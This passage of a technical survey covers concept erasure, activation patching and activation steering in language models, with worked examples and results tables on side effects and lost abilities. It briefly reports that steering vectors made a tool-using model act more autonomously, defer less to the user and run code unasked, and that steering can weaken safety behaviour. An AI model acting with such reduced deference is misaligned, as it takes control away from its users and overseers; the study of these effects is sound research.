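| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

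A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for a constant guess, yet removing this information does not lower the model's accuracy. So a probe can detect information that the model does not use. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did lower accuracy.

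The random control shows that most of INLP's damage comes from removing so many directions. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions already reduces word accuracy to 12%. Removing the 738 directions INLP chose reduces it to 7%, and this difference is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

In another control, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching a vector for the correct label to each edited activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% with the coarse parts of speech but only to 74% with grammatical roles, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the roles. Even full recovery does not prove that INLP removed only the property, because the labels and the retraining help even when nothing is missing. Adding them to the unedited activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

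The pattern of errors is better evidence that the edit removed the intended property. With the words hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners (words such as "the") from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's guesses changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such changes if the model had lost information about which kind of word belongs in the gap. Elazar and colleagues still advise caution about causal readings, because INLP removes whatever correlates with the labels.

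### Smaller edits give smaller effects

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with visible words, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 360, but a probe could still beat the constant guess. LEACE reduced the rank by 17. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8.

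The choice of method therefore changed the layer at which BERT appeared to use parts of speech most. Layer 11 is more believable than layer 6 because Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect there, using INLP but subtracting the damage from random removal. The peak at layer 6 may be where removing hundreds of directions damages BERT most.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing at the last layer with three removal methods. The table shows word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Unedited accuracy is again 94%.

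| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7% (12%) | 12% (56%) | 62% (90%) |
| INLP, repeated | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

In the repeat, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE, which make smaller edits, did more damage than random removal for all three. Restoring the labels after either of these edits brought accuracy back to about 97% for every property, but restoring the labels for grammatical roles after INLP brought it back only to 87%.

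There is thus fairly good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing the coarse classes reduced performance by 32 percentage points in the original study and by 4 points with LEACE. Removing grammatical roles reduced performance most with INLP, whereas removing the fine parts of speech reduced it most with the other two methods. These results come from a single run, and the repeat did not reproduce the original INLP result for the fine classes.

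The random control is also imperfect because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. When the words were hidden, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after the edit was 0.86 to 0.93 for LEACE, depending on the property, and 0.97 to 0.99 for the matching random removals. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from LEACE making a larger change, regardless of what it removed. A random edit of equal size would be a fairer comparison.

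### Erasing a concept at every layer

If later layers can rebuild an erased concept, one remedy is to erase it at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the activations entering the first layer, apply it, and run that layer on the edited activations. They then fit a new LEACE edit to the activations entering the second layer, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the edits to the original model and applying them together might not work, because each edit changes the activations that the next one receives. INLP is unsuitable for concept scrubbing because applying it at several layers makes a model output gibberish.

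They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the edits and another four million to test them. They compared the results with random removal of the same rank and with SAL, a cruder method that doesn't account for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the loss for four of the models in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

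| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. LEACE may overestimate it too. After LEACE scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline, which uses no information about the context. Some of their error must therefore come from the frozen layers mishandling activations unlike those in training, not just from missing information. The LLaMA models still did better than the baseline, but their results may include some of the same error.

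### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a disc to show how easily an edit can leave the range of normal activations. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. They prove that this happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three common kinds of edit in language models, including one along a difference in means. All three moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution, even where the model's behaviour changed as intended.

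An edit can move an activation outside its natural distribution without affecting the output. The top of the two-number network ignores the second coordinate, so an unnatural value there doesn't change the class probability. But suppose the top also contained a unit that lowers the logit by 5 times the amount by which the second coordinate falls below zero. This unit would be inactive on the four inputs used earlier, where the second coordinate is 0 or 0.8. Orthogonal projection moves h = (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) and activates it. The logit falls to −0.2 − 3 = −3.2, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.04. Removing only the concept's true contribution, 1.25v, would give (1.25, 0) and a probability of 0.56. Most of the measured effect would therefore come from a unit that plays no part in the network's normal decisions.

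Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious, and add that the harm depends on the claim being made. An unusual activation is an objection to a claim about how the network normally works, but not to a claim that an edit changes the output. An edit can also alter behaviour that nobody is measuring, so a correct output doesn't prove that the network processed the activation normally.

An activation that a real input can produce may still fail to represent the intended change. Schrouff and colleagues reflected an image's activation across a CAV's decision boundary, which reversed the concept reading. They could construct an image that produced this reversed reading but looked identical to the original, and the network's prediction did not change. They conclude that removing a concept from activations is not equivalent to estimating its causal effect.

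### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Even an edit that changes the output exactly as predicted can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with activation patching, which gives one input's activation the reading that another input has along a direction v:

h′ = h + (v · h_other − v · h)v

Their small network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

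Suppose we now patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two values. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Replacing the first input's component along this direction with the second's adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The edit took the information from the first value, which the output ignores, and put it in the second, which the network otherwise leaves at 0. Replacing both of the first two values with those for x = 5 would instead give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

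Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. The concept was the order of the two names. They used optimisation to search layer 8 for directions along which patching would make the model choose the wrong name. They searched inside the MLP, a block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

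The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed and how often the answer changed. A value over 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average. The "ignored part" is the part of a direction that does not affect the next step. For the MLP, the next step is its output weights. For the residual stream, it is three attention heads that copy the name.

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
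|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 14% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 128% | 63% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |

In the MLP, editing the activation along one direction has a considerable effect, although replacing the whole activation has none. Most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that the output weights ignore. The small network shows the same pattern, but the residual stream does not. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which cannot have learned anything about names. The original MLP may still contain several signals about the names that normally cancel out, but such an effect can occur without them.

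They also found directions that make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the effect again depends on an ignored part of each direction. They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two parts of a network where one passes information about a concept to the other.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom worked on the optimisation method, object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how the network represents information. They point out that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a part that those weights ignore.

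They illustrate this with the direction (0, 0, 1) in the small network, which carries the real signal. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 1 to 5 along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8. A test that removes the ignored part would therefore reject the correct direction. But this remainder has length 0.45. When it is scaled to length 1, as in the code that Makelov and colleagues used, the output is 5 and the direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because with only one output both remainders point the same way. This test therefore cannot separate the two directions in the small network. Replacing whole units can separate them, but only if the units are meaningful parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of their small network would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that the boundary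 between MLPs and attention heads in a language model is less arbitrary, because the two do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The model gets over 90% of the sentences right, so they consider a direction that changes 4% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several blocks usually contribute to one answer, so an edit to one block matters if it removes half the preference. A further criticism is that Makelov and colleagues fitted each fact-recall direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may do no more than produce the other answer. That criticism does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

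The two groups agree on much of the evidence, and Wu and colleagues also reached about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. An edit that changes the output shows what effect a direction can have, which may differ from its effect in normal use. The risk of confusing the two is greatest when someone chooses a direction for its effect on the output. A difference in means is safer in this respect. In the small network, it is proportional to (1, 0, 1), so patching along it never changes the unused second value. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and checking which parts of the model write to and read from a direction.

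### Checking edits against real changes to the input

A researcher can avoid unnatural activations by changing the input and letting the whole network process it. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines a concept's effect by changing that concept in a text while holding fixed everything else that went into producing the text. The individual causal concept effect is the model's output for the changed text minus its output for the original. The causal concept effect is the average difference over many texts. An edit estimates the concept's effect well if its score is close to this difference.

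In the two-number network, the input with both concepts has the activation (2.6, 0.8) and a class probability of 0.83. The matching input without the first concept has the activation (2, 0). The table compares this real change with three edits to the first activation.

| Change | Resulting activation | Class probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real input without the concept | (2, 0) | 0.73 | −0.10 |
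| Subtract v | (2, 0) | 0.73 | −0.10 |
| LEACE | (2.3, 0.4) | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| Orthogonal projection to zero | (1.28, −0.96) | 0.57 | −0.26 |

Projection overstates the effect because the reading of 2.2 includes 1.2 from the second concept. LEACE understates the effect because it moves the input to the average amount of the concept, halfway between present and absent. LEACE therefore hides the concept well but gives a poor estimate of what would happen without it.

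Testing real networks requires pairs of real inputs. For CEBaB, the 2022 benchmark of text classifiers, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. *LIBERTy* simulates realistic scenarios from causal graphs, which specify how concepts affect one another and the text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether the concepts that affect a language model's answers are the ones that appear in its explanations. It removes concepts from medical questions, and removes or replaces them in questions about social bias. It also reports a 90% interval for each effect, which would be useful for activation edits too.

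An edit's effect can differ from the real effect even when the edit is not faulty. Changing the input affects every layer and can change other concepts that depend on the first, while an edit at layer 11 misses any use the network made of the concept before that layer. A matching effect also does not prove that the edit works through the network's own use of the concept. In the network with three hidden values, patching along the misleading direction gives an output of 5, as does a real input of 5. Comparing outputs would give this edit a perfect score, although it works through a value that the network never uses.

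## How edits change what they were not meant to change

The simplest cause of side effects is overlap between concept directions. Unless two directions are at right angles, moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. After v is removed, the reading along u is

u · h′ = u · h − (v · h)(u · v)

In the example, v · h = 2 and u · v = 0.6, so removal changes the second concept's reading by −1.2, from 2 to 0.8. After αv is added, the reading is

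u · h′ = u · h + α(u · v)

so a step of strength 1 changes it by +0.6, to 2.6. Addition has the same side effect on every activation, but the side effect of removal depends on how much there is to remove. An activation of (0, 1) has a reading of only 0.8 along v, so removal changes its reading along u by −0.48.

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, ignoring the sign. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, which gives a cosine of 0.025, so overlap matters mainly between concepts whose directions are much closer than random ones.

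A change in a reading also matters only if later layers use that reading. The top of the two-number network uses u · h, so adding v raises the class probability. Suppose the top instead measured the second concept with the detecting direction (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to v. The reading would be 1.25 both before and after the edit, so the overlap between u and v would do no harm.

### What later layers do to an edit

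Making the edit perpendicular to u removes the overlap, but later nonlinear layers can still produce a side effect. Subtracting 0.6u from v leaves (0, 0.8). Adding this to h = (2, 1) gives (2, 1.8), so the reading of the second concept along u stays at 2. But suppose a unit in a later layer outputs the amount by which the second coordinate exceeds 1.5, or zero if it does not, and adds this to the second concept. The unit outputs 0 for h and 0.3 after the edit, so the second concept rises by 0.3. Half the edit would reach only (2, 1.4) and leave the second concept unchanged, so side effects need not be proportional to the size of the edit.

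In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found side effects of this kind in the language model Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it on documents about a fictitious character who loves owls and acacia trees. When asked, the trained model expressed neither preference. They then steered it towards owls with a difference-in-means direction. At the best settings it chose the owl as its favourite animal every time, and at some settings it also chose the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of answers. Steering a copy that had not been trained on the documents did not produce the acacia preference.

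To test whether overlap between the two directions explained this effect, the paper extracted a direction for the acacia preference and subtracted the owl vector's component along it. Steering with the remaining vector still produced the owl preference every time, and the acacia preference in up to 70% of answers. For two other characters, the subtraction lowered the highest rate of the second behaviour from 90% to 80% and from 70% to 60%. These are the highest rates over many layers and strengths, so small differences between them mean little. Still, overlap between the extracted directions cannot explain most of the effect. Training on the documents created the link, but the paper does not establish how the network stores it.

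In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tried partial and full versions of the same correction on steering directions for the Big Five personality traits. They concluded that the traits occupy a slightly coupled subspace and so cannot be controlled fully independently.

An edit at one layer also affects the layers after it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering shifted the next layer's activations almost uniformly, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The similarity fell over the following layers, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the end. Later layers can also undo an edit. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which write by gradually turning noise into text, and edits their internal representation of how far this process has gone. After an edit at layer 6, probes in the final layers gave almost the same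 readings as without the edit, unless the edit was extreme.

Layers also differ in how much later computation amplifies an edit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this by adding random vectors with 1% of the activation's length and dividing the change in the output logits by the length of the added vector. Steering at a layer where this ratio is high may have unpredictable effects.

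Nonlinearity matters less for small edits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives formulas in which the downstream effect is proportional to the edit. These formulas leave out terms that grow with the square of the edit's size, so doubling the edit doubles the predicted effect but roughly quadruples the error. A linear forecast that works reasonably well for weak steering can therefore fail for strong steering.

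### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Most studies of steering measure only a few chosen outcomes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on every other behaviour in a list of 67. The list includes asking clarifying questions, giving examples, showing empathy, writing tests for code and admitting uncertainty. They call the effect of steering one behaviour on another a cross-effect.

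They used three language models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and used the difference in mean activations as the steering direction. They added it at a layer near the middle of the network. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They tested cross-effects for significance only when steering with these directions.

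A behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear, so they wrote 96 prompts, 16 for each of six situations, such as fixing code, answering an angry customer or writing a story. For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent and generated four answers per prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

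For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the steering strength. Suppose strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04 give average thoroughness scores of 2.00, 2.05, 2.10, 2.15 and 2.20. The slope is then 2.5 points per unit of strength. Because the usable range of strengths differs between directions, they multiplied the average slope over all prompts by the width of that range. In this example the width is 0.08, so the effect is 0.2 points. They counted an effect as significant if the slopes were consistent enough across prompts, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

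Significant cross-effects appeared in 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. Steering a single behaviour therefore changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points, but some were much larger. These are among the strongest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behaviour | Affected behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
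| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Writing simply for novices | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Writing punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

The experiment could not detect effects much smaller than 0.1 points, so the true share of affected pairs may be higher. In a small control test, edits of the same size along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the size of the edits alone does not explain the effects. Analyzing separate halves of the prompts gave similar rankings of the effects, with correlations of 0.73–0.86.

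A second language model ranked answers almost exactly as the first judge did (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the first judge's scores, the ratings met the agreement standard set in advance for only four. The table of cross-effects is therefore good evidence of what language models detect in the text, but weaker evidence of what a human reader would notice.

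### A few shared patterns

The cross-effects are far from independent. Approximating each entry in the table as the product of two numbers explains about 64% of the variance in all three models. The first number is how much the steered behaviour lengthens and elaborates the model's answers, and the second is how the affected behaviour responds to elaboration. The pattern ranges from answers in which the model takes initiative, gives examples and explains background to punchy answers that cover only what the user asked.

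Most of the shared pattern seems to come from steering itself, not from the judge rating long answers higher on everything. When Ong and colleagues checked answers written without steering, the strongest pattern explained at most 10% of the variance. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects.

The pattern describes the whole table much better than it describes individual entries. It includes most of the largest effects, but 43–50% of the significant effects come mostly from something else. Someone who knew only that a direction makes answers longer would miss many of its side effects.

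*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a similar pattern when steering five traits, including persistence and caution about risk, in a model that can use tools. Every vector mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less to the user. The vectors for persistence and risk raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed their intended traits by only 0.52 and 0.40. The vectors did have different effects on tool calls. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector reduced this to 5% and raised the share of calls that ran code from 0% to 48%, while the vector for tool use mostly produced web searches.

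### Why similar directions can have opposite effects

Steering towards one concept can change another, and the two concepts often affect each other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing steering directions, can't predict this difference. Even if similar directions tend to have similar effects, the similarity of u to v always equals the similarity of v to u.

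Such reversals are common. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Most of these pairs also passed a stricter test that required both effects to be significant together.

Suppose steering behaviour A raises behaviour B by 0.3 points, but steering B lowers A by 0.3. No symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly, because it must predict the same value for each. Any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of them. Predicting zero gives the smallest total squared error, but it is also the prediction one would make for two unrelated behaviours.

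In practice, similarity predicts cross-effects even less well than its symmetry alone would explain. If the two effects in a fifth of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get the sign right for nine tenths of all effects, by getting one right in each of those pairs and both right in the rest. Ong and colleagues fitted a line predicting cross-effects from similarity, leaving out one behaviour at a time, and tested it on the behaviour left out. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen.

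Of the adjusted versions they also tried, cosine similarity after whitening was the best, explaining 21% in the smaller Gemma model and 23% in the larger one. Plain cosine similarity remained the best in Qwen. Choosing the right version for a new model would require first measuring the cross-effects, which the prediction was meant to avoid.

### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues get better predictions by treating the steered and affected behaviours differently. They represent the steered behaviour i by its steering direction vᵢ, because that is what the edit adds. They represent the affected behaviour j by a probe rⱼ, trained to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers further up. Between the two is a matrix W, which estimates what the intervening layers do. They fit W by regressing the upper layer's activations on the edited layer's activations,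 using ordinary text. The forecast is

predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The matrix carries the steering direction up to the probe's layer, and the probe then measures how much of behaviour j has arrived there.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the layers between the edit and the probes subtract the second coordinate from the first. The first concept's direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), becomes (−0.2, 0.8), while the second's, u = (1, 0), stays the same. If the probe for the first concept is (0.5, 1) and the probe for the second is (1, 0), adding v lowers the second concept's score by 0.2, while adding u raises the first's by 0.5. The cosine similarity between v and u is 0.6, which would predict a rise in both cases.

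Fitting the matrix and the probes takes only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. To test the forecasts, the researchers held out one steered behaviour at a time and predicted how steering it would affect the behaviours they had reliable probes for. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
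|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probes without the matrix W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to the real shift | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast is clearly better than cosine similarity but far below the limit. For the fourth row, the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the measured shift, but the predictions improved noticeably in only one model, so more of the error comes from the probes than from the matrix. The probes were trained to recognise behaviours in natural activations, and steering may produce changes unlike any in their training data. Refitting them to measured side effects raised the correlation to 0.65–0.70, but that requires the measurements a forecast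 is meant to replace.

The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the predicted direction was correct 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct 50–58% of the time. When these effects were also among the largest 10% measured, the predicted direction was correct at least 90% of the time. However, the predicted top 10% included only about a fifth of the largest measured effects.

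Cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. This is not very surprising, because when two behaviours affect each other, both effects usually have the same sign. The forecast's firmer advantages are better ranking and wider coverage. It needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, so it also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

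The size of an effect depends mostly on the affected behaviour, because some behaviours change whatever one steers. When behaviours were ranked by their average response to other steering directions, 42–54% of the top five showed truly large effects, compared with 25–34% when they were ranked by the forecast. Ranking by average response requires a table of measured effects, but someone who plans to steer the same model many times could measure the effects once and reuse the table. They could then use the forecast to predict which way the most sensitive behaviours will move.

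### Damage to abilities and text quality

Besides changing style, an edit can make the model worse at mathematics or its text less fluent, just as erasing a concept can destroy information needed for another task. Several studies cited by Ong and colleagues report that steering a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safety behaviour.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the damage from 23 ways of controlling two sizes of Gemma 2. Its test suite, SteerScope, rates from 0 to 2 how clearly the answers express a wanted concept. It also includes eleven other measures: fluency, relevance to the user's request, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, unsafe answers and needless refusals. The researchers divide the decline in each of these by the width of its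 scale, so a fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.6 on a two-point scale counts as 0.2, and a fall in exam accuracy from 70% to 60% counts as 0.1. The composite side effect is the average over all eleven.

Stronger steering generally expressed the concept more clearly but also did more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained edit, applied at every layer, raised the concept rating by 1.30 points in the larger model, with a composite side effect of 0.12, and by 1.20 points in the smaller model, with a side effect of 0.11. No activation edit, at any strength, both expressed the concept more clearly than prompting and did less damage.

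This conclusion does not depend on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts at once. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. The trained edit can still be the better choice for someone who needs a concept to be very prominent and will accept the damage.

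Tests on one kind of prompt may also underestimate side effects. Yang and colleagues selected each method's strength using English prompts, then tested the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes for the smaller model, all on two-point scales, with English first, then the average of the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
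|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Trained edit at all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference in means added the concept equally well in the other languages but did more than twice as much damage. Someone who checked only whether the concept still appeared would have missed the extra damage. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to single-layer edits in the smaller model, because Yang and colleagues made them at layer 20 in both models, which is about halfway through the larger model but three quarters of the way through the smaller one.

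In the smaller model, weak steering along some concept directions slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Reversing the direction eliminated the gains or turned them into losses, which should not happen if any small disturbance improves accuracy. Some of the side effects on ability therefore depend on which concept the edit adds.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much greater damage with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool selects sparse autoencoder directions and sets how far to change each one. The researchers requested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions and explained their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated each explanation for the requested behaviour and for coherence, with 5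 as the best score.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Accuracy fell most for behaviours that exam answers do not normally show. Steering the smaller model to be humorous reduced its accuracy to 32%, and steering it to be educational reduced it to 25%, the same as random guessing among four options. Steering it to be concise left accuracy at 61%.

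Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. But prompting raised the larger model's behaviour rating by only 0.02, and such a small change would not be expected to reduce accuracy much. The accuracy figures also count an answer as wrong if the model did not mark it in the required format, so some of the loss may reflect a failure to finish the task properly rather than a loss of knowledge. The study tested only one steering tool on one family of models, and it did not vary the strength set by the tool.

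Other results suggest that large losses are avoidable. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Several models, tested at every 10 degrees around the full circle, mostly kept their benchmark scores. The exception was a small Qwen model, which got worse on every benchmark between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this to another feature that shares the plane, which would be a form of overlap.

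Side effects also depend on the strength of the edit. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge whether an argument is logically valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. Text stayed fluent at the strengths that worked best, about 0.4 to 0.6, and clearly deteriorated only from 0.8. But other abilities could suffer even when the text was fluent. Because the edit suppresses the content of the argument, performance on tasks that need factual knowledge fell sharply, while formal logic often held up better.

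*Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the damage from strong steering to unnatural activations. Moving an activation further along a concept direction usually takes it further from the activations that occurred in training, so the later layers process it less reliably, whatever the concept.

Even a moderate edit can do damage if it acts on text that needs no correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares several ways to make Llama-3.3-70B more honest. One of them lowered the model's MMLU score by only about 3 points. Another, which intervenes whenever a token's activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary, lowered it by 16 points. Neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting answers that were not dishonest. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when the target was compassion.

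## Ways to keep an edit narrow

Changing what an edit subtracts, when it is applied, its form or its strength can reduce its side effects. SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE narrow an edit by protecting one labelled task, and the forecasts described above can identify some side effects in advance. The methods below are meant to protect other concepts, or the model's general abilities, without task labels.

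### Subtracting only the concept's share

In the running example, h = 1.25v + 1.25u. Orthogonal projection subtracts 2v, more than the concept's share of 1.25v. This leaves −0.75v + 1.25u, which contains a negative amount of the concept. Subtracting only the concept's share leaves 1.25u, or (1.25, 0).

To find a concept's share, one has to know which other concepts the activation contains. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, do this for language models with a large dictionary of concepts:

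1. GPT-4 writes about 30 short texts for each of 40,000 common English words. The researchers run the texts through the model and extract a direction for each word at each layer.
2. For a given aim, such as less toxic text, GPT-4 sorts the words into those to remove and those to keep.
3. While the model runs, an optimiser approximates each activation as a weighted sum of the directions. Whatever the sum misses is the residual.
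4. The edit sets the weights of the unwanted words to zero, then adds the remaining terms and the residual back together.

A dictionary of 40,000 directions has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so many different sums fit the same activation. The optimiser therefore minimises half the squared length of the residual plus a penalty on the weights that favours sums with few concepts. With only the unwanted direction in the dictionary and no penalty, the result would be orthogonal projection.

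The estimated share depends on both the dictionary and the penalty. With only u and v in the dictionary and a penalty of 0.2 per unit of weight, the estimated weights for h are 1.125 instead of 1.25, so a tenth of the concept stays in the residual. If the dictionary also contained a unit direction parallel to h, 2.24 units of that direction would have a smaller total weight than 1.25v + 1.25u. The optimiser would then give v a weight of zero, and removing v would leave h unchanged.

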